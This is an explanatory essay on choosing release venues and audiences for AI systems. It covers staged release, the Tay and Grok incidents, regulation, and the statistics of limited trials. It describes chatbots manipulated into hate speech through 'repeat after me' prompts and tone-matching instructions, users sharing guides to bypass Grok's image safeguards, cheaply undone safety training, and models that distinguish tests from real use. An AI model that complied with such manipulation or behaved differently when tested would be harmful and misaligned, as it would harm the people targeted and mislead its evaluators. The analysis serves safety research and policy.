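# Release venue and audience as a safety decision for new AI systems

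## What choosing a release venue and audience means

The release venue of an AI system is where people get access to it, such as the developer's own app, a programming interface (API) through which other companies' software sends it requests, a social network, a region, or a set of downloadable files. The audience is the people or organisations who may use the system at a given stage. Many developers make both choices several times for the same system because they practise staged release, which means widening access in steps, with a decision between steps.

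Companies choose release venues partly for reach and revenue. The choice is also a safety decision because the same model reaches different people in different venues, and its developer has far more power to monitor and correct it in some than in others. The usual term, "deployment", doesn't distinguish between venues. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, defines deployment as putting a system into operational use and making it available to users in real-world settings. That definition covers both a trial with twenty testers and a launch to a billion people.

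### Six choices in one launch

When launching an AI system, a developer makes several choices, including who may use it, where they will find it, and which functions they get. A chatbot that only answers questions can do less damage than the same model with permission to browse the web or run code. Bengio and colleagues count permission to fine-tune a model (to train it further on one's own data) as a separate level of access from permission to query it.

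The developer also chooses whether outputs are public. A bad answer on a social network reaches strangers and carries the developer's name, while one in a private chat reaches one person, who may have asked for it. If the system learns from its users, hostile users can change how it behaves towards everyone else. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, both replied publicly and learned from users. Finally, the developer decides whether it will be able to withdraw the system, which usually depends on whether anyone else gets a copy.

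These six choices constrain one another. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can revise all six soon after release, but publishing the model's files permanently settles who can use it, which functions they can use and whether it can be withdrawn.

### The stages in order

The first stage is internal use, in which the developer's own staff and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) work with a new system before outsiders have it. The developer holds every copy and every log, so it could in principle see and stop everything the system does, but this is harder in practice. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that employees may be able to rewrite the system's standing instructions, connect it to other AI systems and let it start training runs. They also note that an internal system tends to change continuously,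 without the version numbers that would prompt a fresh check. Switching such a system off also leaves in place the code it has already written. Outsiders see only what the company chooses to tell them, because there are no user reports, press coverage or independent research.

A closed beta is a test release open only to invited or accepted users. The developer can learn from outsiders while still knowing which account sent each request, and can close any account. Access can still spread a little beyond the approved users because, as Solaiman (2023) observes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a developer cannot fully monitor whether people share a screen or a password.

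Trusted testers are outside people or organisations whom the developer has chosen and vetted for early access. Much of their work is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, and they may get access to more of the system than beta users do. Anthropic chose this stage for Claude Mythos Preview. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, writes that officials are worried about how skilled this line of models is at finding software flaws. The developer can end a tester's access but cannot take back what the tester has learned. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Release* that a developer who selects testers by field of expertise may miss contributions that nobody foresaw. Some developers bring in trusted testers before the closed beta, or run the two together.

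When a developer launches a system in one region, people can use it without applying for the first time. The developer keeps all the controls of a hosted service and can close access in that region again, but it is less able to keep out people from other regions. Solaiman and colleagues note that developers restrict access by location and age by blocking internet addresses or setting limits in the terms of use, and that verification varies in reliability.

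General availability is the stage at which anyone who accepts the ordinary terms can use the system. A developer that hosts a closed model can still send a fix to every user at once, so it keeps much of its ability to undo problems. But it becomes harder for the developer to see how people use the system, because monitoring costs rise with traffic and more users bring more languages and more unforeseen purposes.

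At the last stage, open weights, anyone can download the model's weights, the numerical parameters it acquired in training, so nobody can recall it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) identifies this as the point where release becomes irreversible, and classes internal use, hosted apps and APIs as reversible. Hosting sites can take the files down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier for casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer can no longer monitor its use, limit the rate of use, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse or discontinue the model. They also cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Meta model, Llama 2-Chat 70B,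 for under $200 of computing.

A developer can reach this stage by accident. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers first and release the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began.

Suppose a company builds Larch, a chatbot that answers questions and can run code, and a user finds a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. How much the company notices, and how much it can do, depends on the stage at which this happens.

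| Stage | Who has Larch, and where | What the company can see | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 400 staff and their agents, on company servers | Every session, if somebody reads the logs | Everything except work Larch has already done |
| Closed beta | 2,000 people from a waiting list, in a test app | Each account's requests, though not who borrowed the password | One account or the whole beta |
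| Trusted testers | 30 vetted labs and security firms, through an API | Requests, plus the testers' written reports | Access, but not what the testers know |
| One region | Any adult in Canada, in the public app | Ordinary use, including some from people who hide their location | A function or the whole region, but not answers already copied |
| General availability | Anyone who accepts the terms, in the app and the API | Samples and automatic alarms, since nobody can read it all | The model, for all users at once |
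| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Download counts and whatever users publish | Nothing in existing copies; a repaired version helps only those who install it |

### What venue and audience are not

Choosing a release venue is mostly a separate decision from choosing how open to make a system, though people often treat both as one argument about "open" and "closed" AI. Openness concerns which parts of a system a developer publishes, such as the weights, code and training data. Midjourney, an image generator with closed weights, has reached its users through both a bot on the chat platform Discord and a website, which are quite different venues for the same model. Many people who use an open-weight model never download it and instead use a hosted chat page, where the host can filter and log as it likes. The two decisions overlap when a developer releases downloadable files,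 which are both a venue and a degree of openness.

Safeguards are also distinct from venue and audience. They include training a model to refuse harmful requests, and safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests or answers and block dangerous ones. A developer can release a model with strong safeguards to an audience that includes many attackers, or restrict access to a model with almost none. Kwon and Casper report that frontier companies often internally use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A small audience therefore doesn't show that a model is well protected, and may be why the developer felt able to leave the safeguards off.

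In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) treat safety measures as an attribute of the whole system, including the model, interface, filters and logs. They say that safety depends on the setting in which people use the system. That seems right, and it explains why testing the bare model cannot settle whether a given launch is safe. It also explains tiered access, in which a developer gives different audiences the same model with different safeguards or functions, so the choice of audience determines the safeguards.

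### Where the ideas come from

Much of the early debate grew out of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that this was the wrong approach because the smaller models were worse at everything, including harmless work, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it freely. More generally, it argues that developers cannot limit users to good uses of a model by adjusting how much information they publish. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and could use it without restriction.

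Shevlane's alternative, structured access, treats a model as both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. The developer lets people use the tool without giving them the information. This requires use controls, which govern who may use the system, for what, when and where. It also requires controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from getting round the use controls by altering the model or building their own. Some use controls are in the software and others are in the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet users and turn away anyone who plans to use it for diagnosis. Choosing the audience can therefore serve the same purpose as building a safeguard into the model. Structured access works best when the model stays on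 the developer's servers. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API.

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the companies that hold the models. Shevlane replies that open release gives each user the freedom to use the technology but gives nobody a say in the common rules for it, and that governments or civil bodies could set those rules instead. This reply depends on how good those bodies are, and where none exists, the company decides.

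Solaiman's paper uses systems published from 2018 to 2022 to describe a gradient of six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but their risks are harder for the developer to control. Solaiman treats the choice between gated access for selected people and public access as separate from the technical form, so even a downloadable model can be gated, though not reliably. Gradual release fits awkwardly among the six levels because it describes how access changes over time, while the others describe the access itself. GPT-2, which Solaiman places at that level, ended up downloadable. Release is easier to think about as three separate variables: the form of access, the audience, and the order in which a developer changes them.

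In 2025, Solaiman, Bommasani and others argued that releasing a system does not by itself make it accessible. Running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight specialised chips, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more, so its actual audience was much smaller than the general public. A simple chat page widens the audience to people with no technical skill, a few of them malicious. For safety, who can use a system in practice matters more than who is allowed to, but that group changes over time. Small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, for example, already ran on a personal computer.

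A system at the level Solaiman called fully closed can still be in use inside the company that developed it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the research organisation Apollo Research, treats this internal use as a form of deployment and predicts that the most advanced systems will appear inside companies first.

The purpose of choosing an audience has also widened. Shevlane mostly wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) adds the aim of giving defenders of computer networks a head start, through an approach called differential access. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities to everyone, manage access to riskier ones, and by default deny the most dangerous to all but a few selected defenders. The argument rests on the claim that attackers will get similar tools anyway, by theft or from open models just behind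 the frontier, so denying access to everyone would mainly deprive defenders. The strength of this argument depends on how long the head start lasts.

"Staged" release can mean several things. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) would release the components in stages, starting with research papers, then an API, then the weights. Bengio and colleagues use the term for release to progressively larger groups of people. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as summarized by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, combines form and audience. The mitigations that developers must consider include starting with API access for registered users and opening access further after successful monitoring. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers publish weights only after safety has been demonstrated.

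Toh and Jain go furthest from the original picture, in which the developer chooses. They want regulators or standards bodies to assign every system to one of three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. Only the frontier tier would be restricted to vetted users. No such scheme is in force, but governments have begun to choose audiences. O'Brien reports that in June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the Trump administration had approved.

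### Three questions for every venue

Whoever does the choosing, three questions apply to each venue, from a company's own servers to a public download.

1. Who can attack the system here? The answer takes in how many hostile people can reach it, what skill they need, and what they gain by succeeding.
2. How fast do people find faults, and how fast can the developer undo them? A small audience holds fewer attackers, but also fewer people who might stumble on a fault and report it.
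3. What has the developer shown before it widens access? Much of the public evidence comes in a system card, the developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a clean result at one stage may not carry over to the next.

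## How the venue affects who attacks a new system

A system can face far more trouble from hostile users in one venue than in another with the same number of users. Besides audience size, its exposure depends on what share of users are hostile, whether they can coordinate, how often their attempts succeed, how many people see the results, and how long the results stay up.

### Multiplying the parts

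A rough estimate of exposure comes from multiplying the parts together:

exposure = users × hostile share × attempts per hostile user × chance of success × viewers per hour × hours online

We account for coordination in the number of attempts per hostile user, because people who share methods have more to try. Suppose the company behind Larch, an invented chatbot, can offer it either to 1,000 vetted testers in a private app or to 10 million people on a social network, where it answers in public. All numbers in the table are invented.

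| Part | 1,000 vetted testers, private app | 10 million public users, social network |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are hostile | 0.1% (1 person) | 0.5% (50,000 people) |
| Attempts per hostile user | 1 | 4 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 5% |
| Successful attempts | 0.05 | 10,000 |
| Viewers of each result, per hour | 1 | 50 |
| Hours until someone removes it | 2 | 10 |
| Total views of harmful output | 0.1 | 5,000,000 |

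The public launch leads to 50 million times as many views of harmful output, although its audience is 10,000 times as large. The remaining factor of 5,000 arises because the hostile share of the audience is five times as high, each attacker makes four times as many attempts, and harmful output gets 50 times as many viewers per hour and stays online five times as long. The chance of success is the same in both columns because the model and its safeguards are the same.

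Vetted testers also attack the system, often with more skill than the public. They don't count as hostile here because they report what they find, so the developer can fix it. The one hostile person in the first column is someone who passed the vetting.

The averages don't show how soon a large public gets its first success. At a 5% chance per attempt, 14 independent attempts make at least one success more likely than not. The testers' column contains one hostile attempt, compared with 200,000 in the public column. In 2025, for instance, members of the public fully broke an Anthropic safeguard after invited testers had failed to fully break an earlier version.

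Real attacks can be worse than the multiplication suggests because the factors affect one another. Once a working method circulates, the chance that someone copying it succeeds might rise from 5% to 50%, which would raise the total to 50 million views. Visible successes also attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

Counting views makes sense for insults and abusive images. It makes less sense for instructions for building a weapon, where one success in private may be enough to cause harm. For that kind of danger, the count should include successful attempts, not views. The public launch is then 200,000 times as exposed, with a factor of 10,000 coming from the size of the audience and the remaining factor of 20 from other differences.

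### Tay's sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit unveiled the chatbot Tay on Wednesday 23 March 2016. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that the company was apologising for it by Friday. Tay imitated the writing style of a 19-year-old American woman. It answered people on Twitter and several other apps, and could caption photos they sent. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Microsoft advertised on Tay's website that the more people chatted with it, the smarter it would get.

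In a public statement on 25 March, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, said the team had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions to make conversations with it a positive experience. Some of the filtering was visible to users. When they brought up Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014, Tay gave safe, canned answers.

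Once Microsoft's team was comfortable with how Tay behaved, they wanted a broader group of people to talk to it, and expected the system to improve through those conversations. They chose Twitter, which Lee called the logical place to engage with a massive group of users. Reaching so many users also exposed Tay to people who wanted to see it misbehave, and Tay answered them publicly under its own name.

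Within hours, users were getting Tay to post racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Many told it to "repeat after me" and supplied the words. Outsiders still don't know whether Microsoft built that command in or Tay had picked it up from conversation. Tay also wrote some offensive messages without being given the words. When asked whether it had happened, Tay replied that the Holocaust was made up. Microsoft began deleting posts and then suspended the account about 16 hours after launch. By then, Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, or about 100 times a minute, far too fast for staff to read each message before it went out.

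A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek on the Thursday that some users had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). Lee went further the next day, writing that some people had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack. He said Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a critical oversight about this one, and that the company took full responsibility for not foreseeing it.

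That is a fairly direct admission, but Lee left out most of what another developer would need in order to learn from it. He did not identify the vulnerability, say how many people took part in the user studies, or say whether anyone had asked them to be malicious. Tests designed around a positive experience could easily have missed the problem. He also did not explain why a system still learning to talk needed to answer in public, or say who was watching it on the first night. Motherboard, a technology news site, criticised Microsoft for apparently overlooking that Twitter was often a hub for abusive language.

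Lee also offered no evidence of coordination. There may well have been some, but the attack didn't depend on it, because strangers on a public network can copy one another's attacks. Each reply was public, so anyone who saw it could tell which phrase had worked and try it too.

Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online on 30 March during testing. Tay posted about drugs, then got stuck repeating several times a second that people were too fast and should take a rest. Because each message mentioned Tay's own username, they appeared in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took Tay down again and set the account to private, so that new followers needed approval. This time the fault reached a mass audience without an attack, because the test could still post to the public account.

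### Why Xiaoice and Zo had less trouble

Microsoft had reason to expect better. It had released a similar chatbot, Xiaoice, in China in 2014, and the technology site Ars Technica reported that there had apparently been no major incident. Lee wrote that some 40 million people were using Xiaoice, while Ars Technica reported 40 million conversations, a much smaller claim. In December 2016 Microsoft tried again in English with Zo, which it launched on the messaging app Kik and later brought to other services. Zo lasted until 2019.

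Platform culture is one explanation for the difference. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a New York Times report that people often turned to Xiaoice when they had a broken heart, had lost a job or felt down. People who want comfort from a chatbot have little reason to corrupt it. Tay's profile advertised an "AI with zero chill", which reads more like a dare. The Harvard course essay *Tay* suggests that another persona and a shared purpose, such as advancing AI research, might have attracted a less destructive crowd, and it accepts that the crowd might have been smaller. The idea is plausible but untested, and Microsoft wanted a large crowd.

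Moderation also affects who attacks a system. Peter Bright argued in Ars Technica, in a passage that Santa Clara University reproduces, that censorship may have protected Xiaoice. Chinese platforms delete forbidden messages and close the accounts of people who post them, so users restrain themselves, and people who want to teach a chatbot to misbehave have little lasting material to work with. This reduces the share of users who are hostile, makes methods harder to pass around, and shortens the time that whatever gets through stays up.

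But strict moderation also changes what counts as a failure. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent removed Xiaoice from its messaging service QQ after the bot gave politically awkward answers, and Xiaoice afterwards avoided sensitive political terms. Users had still been able to get unacceptable replies from it, but different people found them unacceptable.

Neither Chinese culture nor Chinese censorship can explain why Zo caused less controversy than Tay, because Zo talked to English-speaking users. Zo mostly answered in private chats and had much heavier filters than Tay, and the effects of these two differences are hard to separate. Zo refused to discuss any mention of the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, though it would talk about Christianity. But the filters can't be the only reason Zo caused less controversy, because it still misbehaved. In 2017, it told a BuzzFeed News reporter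 in a conversation about healthcare that the Qur'an was very violent. The remark became news because the reporter published it, and Microsoft kept Zo running for two more years.

Private replies probably explain much of the rest, though Xiaoice is an imperfect example because it could also answer in public on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. Tay was available on messaging apps as well as Twitter, but the scandal was about its tweets. This comparison of one bot in two kinds of venue during the same week is a weak natural experiment, since more people may have used Tay on Twitter, and bad replies in private chats leave little public trace.

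The last explanation is a design flaw: Tay would repeat whatever a stranger dictated, which no chatbot should do. The damage from this flaw depends heavily on the venue. In a private chat, users who type "repeat after me" get their own words back and can do little with them beyond taking a screenshot. On Twitter, the same feature let anonymous people publish abuse through Microsoft's account to an audience they could not have reached themselves. Because the flaw and the venue each made the other more harmful, arguing over which was to blame isn't very useful.

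### Grok repeats the experiment

Grok is the closest thing to a second trial of Tay, with far better technology in the same venue. Elon Musk's company xAI built Grok, which is available on X (formerly Twitter, now under new ownership). Any user can tag Grok under their own or someone else's post, and it replies publicly in the thread. Grok also has its own website and app, where conversations are private by default.

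On 8 July 2025 Grok published antisemitic posts on X, including praise for Hitler, and referred to itself as "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, temporarily switched off Grok's public replies and apologised on 12 July. The company attributed the fault to an update to the software around the X account, not to the underlying language model. The update had reactivated old instructions, including ones to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering and to keep its replies engaging. xAI said this made Grok susceptible for 16 hours to posts by X users, including extremist ones.

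Tay had also lasted about 16 hours, and the mechanisms were similar but not identical. Tay repeated words that users dictated, while Grok had instructions to match the mood of the thread it was in, and some threads were full of bigotry. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with user prompts and too easy to manipulate. That explanation is incomplete, because a few days earlier xAI had also told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company removed that instruction on 8 July.

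xAI said that it had taken out the old code, restructured the system and begun to block hate speech before Grok posts. Poland's government said it would report Grok to the European Commission, and a Turkish court blocked some of its posts over insults to the country's president. The affair bears on venue because xAI's account, if accurate, describes a fault that existed only on X. Instructions written to make a bot entertaining in public threads had turned a capable model into one that any sufficiently ugly conversation could steer.

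### The sexualised images

The second episode was worse and depended less on a technical accident. According to Virginia's lawsuit, as described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), Grok's image generation and editing features became available to all users in December 2025. People soon found they could tag Grok under a stranger's photo and ask it to undress the person or change their clothes, and Grok would post the altered picture as a reply. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that the photos were ordinary ones people had put online, and that the targets included politicians, celebrities and reportedly minors.

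This attack needed almost no skill because, for a time, Grok simply carried out the harmful request. The attacker also didn't have to spread the result separately. The picture appeared under the victim's own post, where the victim's friends and followers would see it, and the request appeared next to it, where others could copy it. The law firm CMS observes in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* that building Grok into X brought its ability to make deepfakes to a much wider audience.

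The number of views is also a poor measure of the harm here. The person in the picture may be one viewer among thousands and still suffer most of the damage, without having agreed to use Grok or accepted its terms. A developer that counts only its own users will leave that person out of its estimate.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, says that Grok generated no less than 23,000 child sexual abuse images in about eleven days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that figure from a sample of Grok's output, so "no less than" is too strong. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year, or about 28 million for each member of a three-person team.

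After Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, the company first restricted the audience by limiting Grok's image generation and editing to paying users. A paywall reduces the number of users and links those who remain to their payment details, which could deter some of them. But a paying abuser can still use the same function, and Virginia alleges that the paywall merely made the abuse profitable.

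X next restricted what the Grok account could do. By 15 January it said that it had stopped the account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, welcomed the change but continued its investigation. Virginia calls X's statements about the change misleading and alleges that people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June the magazine WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website. People were openly sharing guides to getting round the limits.

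WIRED's discovery shows why closing one venue can fail to fully solve the problem. If the model can still make the images and another venue stays open, some of the abuse moves there. Fewer strangers then come across the images by chance, which is an improvement, but people can still download them and post them elsewhere. The discovery doesn't show how many people were still making new images, or whether the total had fallen.

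### What regulators did about Grok

The choice of venue also determined which regulators could act. Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January 2026 under Britain's Online Safety Act, which places duties on services, such as X, where users share material with one another. On 3 February, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, Ofcom concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation. Ofcom could therefore examine the social network that displayed the images but not the company that built the model.

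Ofcom has since narrowed the case. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated in October, reports that some age-restricted pornography on X had remained accessible to unverified accounts under specific conditions, unrelated to Grok. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside the duties that specifically concern children's access to harmful content, without making findings on them. Ofcom is still examining whether X protected people from illegal material, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse images. It could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but has not announced a provisional finding against the company.

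European Union law comes closer to treating the venue as a safety decision in its own right. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced that it would examine whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions to the network (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*). One of the duties at issue is to send the Commission a special risk report before deploying functions that critically affect the platform's risks. Under that rule, adding an unchanged model to a social network can require a new risk assessment.

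Vergnolle found no mention of Grok in X's three annual risk reports. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and considered its controls adequate. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. As of 3 December 2026, the Commission had not decided the case. Vergnolle thinks that enforcing the existing rules would do more than adding new ones. That is a fair point about the reports, but the rules apply to X because it is a very large platform, and they would not apply to a small image-editing app in the same way.

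Since 2 December 2026, the new European ban on AI "nudification" tools has prohibited providers from putting AI systems on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against creating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The duty falls on the provider, so it applies whether the images appear in a public thread or a private app.

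In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued several Musk companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia claims that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users, and is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* that several plaintiffs have also brought private suits, alleging that Grok made naked images from photos taken of them as children. The developer, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, calls such material abhorrent and says that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. It has also brought at least three federal lawsuits against users. According to Clubic, SpaceX put Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents.

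### Exposure with the same number of users

If Larch's 10 million public users got their answers in private chats instead of on the social network, each result might have one viewer an hour for two hours. The same 10,000 successful attempts would then lead to 20,000 views of harmful output instead of 5 million. Changing the venue alone would reduce exposure by a factor of 250, without the company turning anyone away or improving the model. ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public in 2022, gave its answers in private chats from the start.

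The case against public replies is therefore the strongest. They increase the number of viewers, reward people who attack for attention, and show others how to attack. The evidence is a handful of incidents that differ in many other ways, so the factor of 250 illustrates the arithmetic and does not estimate the real effect. But Tay and Grok failed in similar ways on the same network, nine years apart, although they ran on entirely different technology. The one safety benefit of public replies is that outsiders can see a fault without waiting for the company to disclose it.

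A venue is also riskier if users can bring the system into conversations with people who never asked for it. Tay mostly answered those who wrote to it, whereas Grok accepted instructions from one person about another person's photo. A developer could remove much of this danger without ending public replies by letting the system edit only pictures the requester uploaded. Someone could still save a stranger's photo and upload it, but that extra step would deter the many people who join in because a request takes one sentence more than it would deter a determined abuser.

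The danger grows further when the system copies its users by learning from them, as Tay did, repeating them, or matching their tone. A developer can remove this copying from the system before launch, but keeping it is tempting on a social network because a bot that fits into the conversation is more entertaining.

Anonymous accounts that are easy to create let an attacker return after a ban, and slow removal gives the harmful output more time to spread. A developer that releases its system on another company's network may not control the account rules or the removal of posts, and Microsoft controlled neither on Twitter. Musk's companies controlled both the model and the network, and could have changed either before giving the image tools to everyone.

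## What a limited release can and cannot show about safety

If a month of closed testing passes without an incident, how much the developer has learned about the system's failure rate depends mainly on how many times people used the system.

### How many uses it takes to see a fault

Suppose that a fault occurs in a share p of uses, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance that a single use goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is whatever remains:

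chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, the chance of seeing it in a trial of 1,000 uses is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%, so roughly nine such trials in ten would miss it. If the developer then opens the system to everyone and people use it a million times, the fault should occur about 100 times.

More often, the developer has a clean record and wants to know how common a fault could still be. If n uses produce no faults, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is the rate p at which a clean record would have a 5% chance of occurring, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero.

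| Uses in the trial | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 fault | Ceiling on the fault rate after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% | 0.003% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically certain | 0.0003% |

Suppose that the 2,000 people in the closed beta of Larch, the invented chatbot, each send it 50 requests, and nothing goes wrong. The ceiling on the fault rate is then 3 in 100,000 uses. If 10 million members of the public later send 10 requests a day each, that ceiling still allows 3,000 faults a day. The company might accept that many clumsy answers, but not that many deleted customer databases. To bring the ceiling down to one fault a day, it would need 300 million uses without a fault, which is three days of public traffic and more than any beta provides.

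A fault is also counted only if somebody recognises it. If reviewers notice half the faults they see, the ceiling on the fault rate doubles to about 6/n. If nobody is looking for a certain kind of fault, a clean record provides no evidence about it. This is partly how OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, passed its small-scale tests.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

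On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before Nolla issues it. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample.

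If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate. A single error would raise that bound to about 4.7%. If they find no errors in the first 500 cases, the bound falls to about 0.6%. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, instead describes the second stage as roughly the next 500 patients, which would bring the total to about 600 and the bound to about 0.5%. Pooling the two stages assumes that the AI stays the same. If Nolla changes the model after patient 100, the later cases are evidence about a different system.

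These ceilings are high for medicine in general, but Nolla chose a fairly low-risk condition. The pilot covers mild to moderate acne, and the AI refers any case that needs more than a topical treatment to a clinician. An error rate of 0.6% would be much harder to accept for blood thinners.

A physician who reviews a patient's photographs and answers can catch a wrong diagnosis, a drug that clashes with something the patient declared, or a case that the AI should have passed to a human. In the first stage, this stops the error before it reaches the patient, but in the second, the patient may already be using the cream. The physician can't tell from the file that a patient left out an allergy or that the lighting hid a rash. The weekly check-ins may reveal treatments that aren't working or that irritate the skin, but only if patients report these problems. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation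 first may also tend to go along with it, and every such case will count as agreement.

Rare errors will probably go undetected as well. A mistake that affects one patient in 5,000 has about a 9.5% chance of appearing among 500 patients. If the service later grew to 100,000 patients, the same mistake would affect about 20 of them. If physicians checked a weekly sample of 20 cases, they would need 25 weeks to double the 500 they had already reviewed, and errors outside the sample would reach patients without any physician seeing them.

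Nolla also has evidence from before the pilot. Fadul told KSL that the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases, and called the pilot a chance to do it live. Finding no errors in 10,000 cases would put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.03%, but Fadul gave no error count, and a company's test cases may be tidier than the ones patients send in.

Applicants to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can propose safety benchmarks, but the office and the relevant regulator must approve them, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Nolla sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm, which gives Nolla a reason to care about errors that reviewers miss.

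The state may soon distinguish more sharply between the stages. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation for 2027 that the same office posted on 24 November. For a review to be "meaningful" under the draft, a licensed provider must evaluate the output for the individual patient before the patient receives it. Only the reviews of Nolla's first 100 cases would meet that requirement.

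An earlier Utah pilot of Doctronic's AI, which renews existing prescriptions, shows how far live results can fall below the figures a company gives the regulator. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that the AI's recommendations matched those of doctors in more than 99% of cases in Doctronic's data. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that reviewing physicians agreed with only 91% of its recommendations to renew in the first five months of live use. The sample was small and Doctronic's physicians supplied the data, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the true rate of disagreement were 1%, even a sample of 100 would produce nine or more disagreements only about once in a million tries. Either the two figures measure different things or the real patients' cases were harder than the test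 cases.

Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. With no disagreements, the rule of three would have put upper limits of 1.2% and 0.24% on the disagreement rate after 250 and 1,250 patients. The rule doesn't apply because the rate was 9%. The pilot's design worked as intended, since physicians were still checking the AI's decisions. Disagreement isn't the same as harm, because a cautious doctor may want to see the patient first, so the question for Utah is whether the disagreements were serious.

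### When later use differs from the trial

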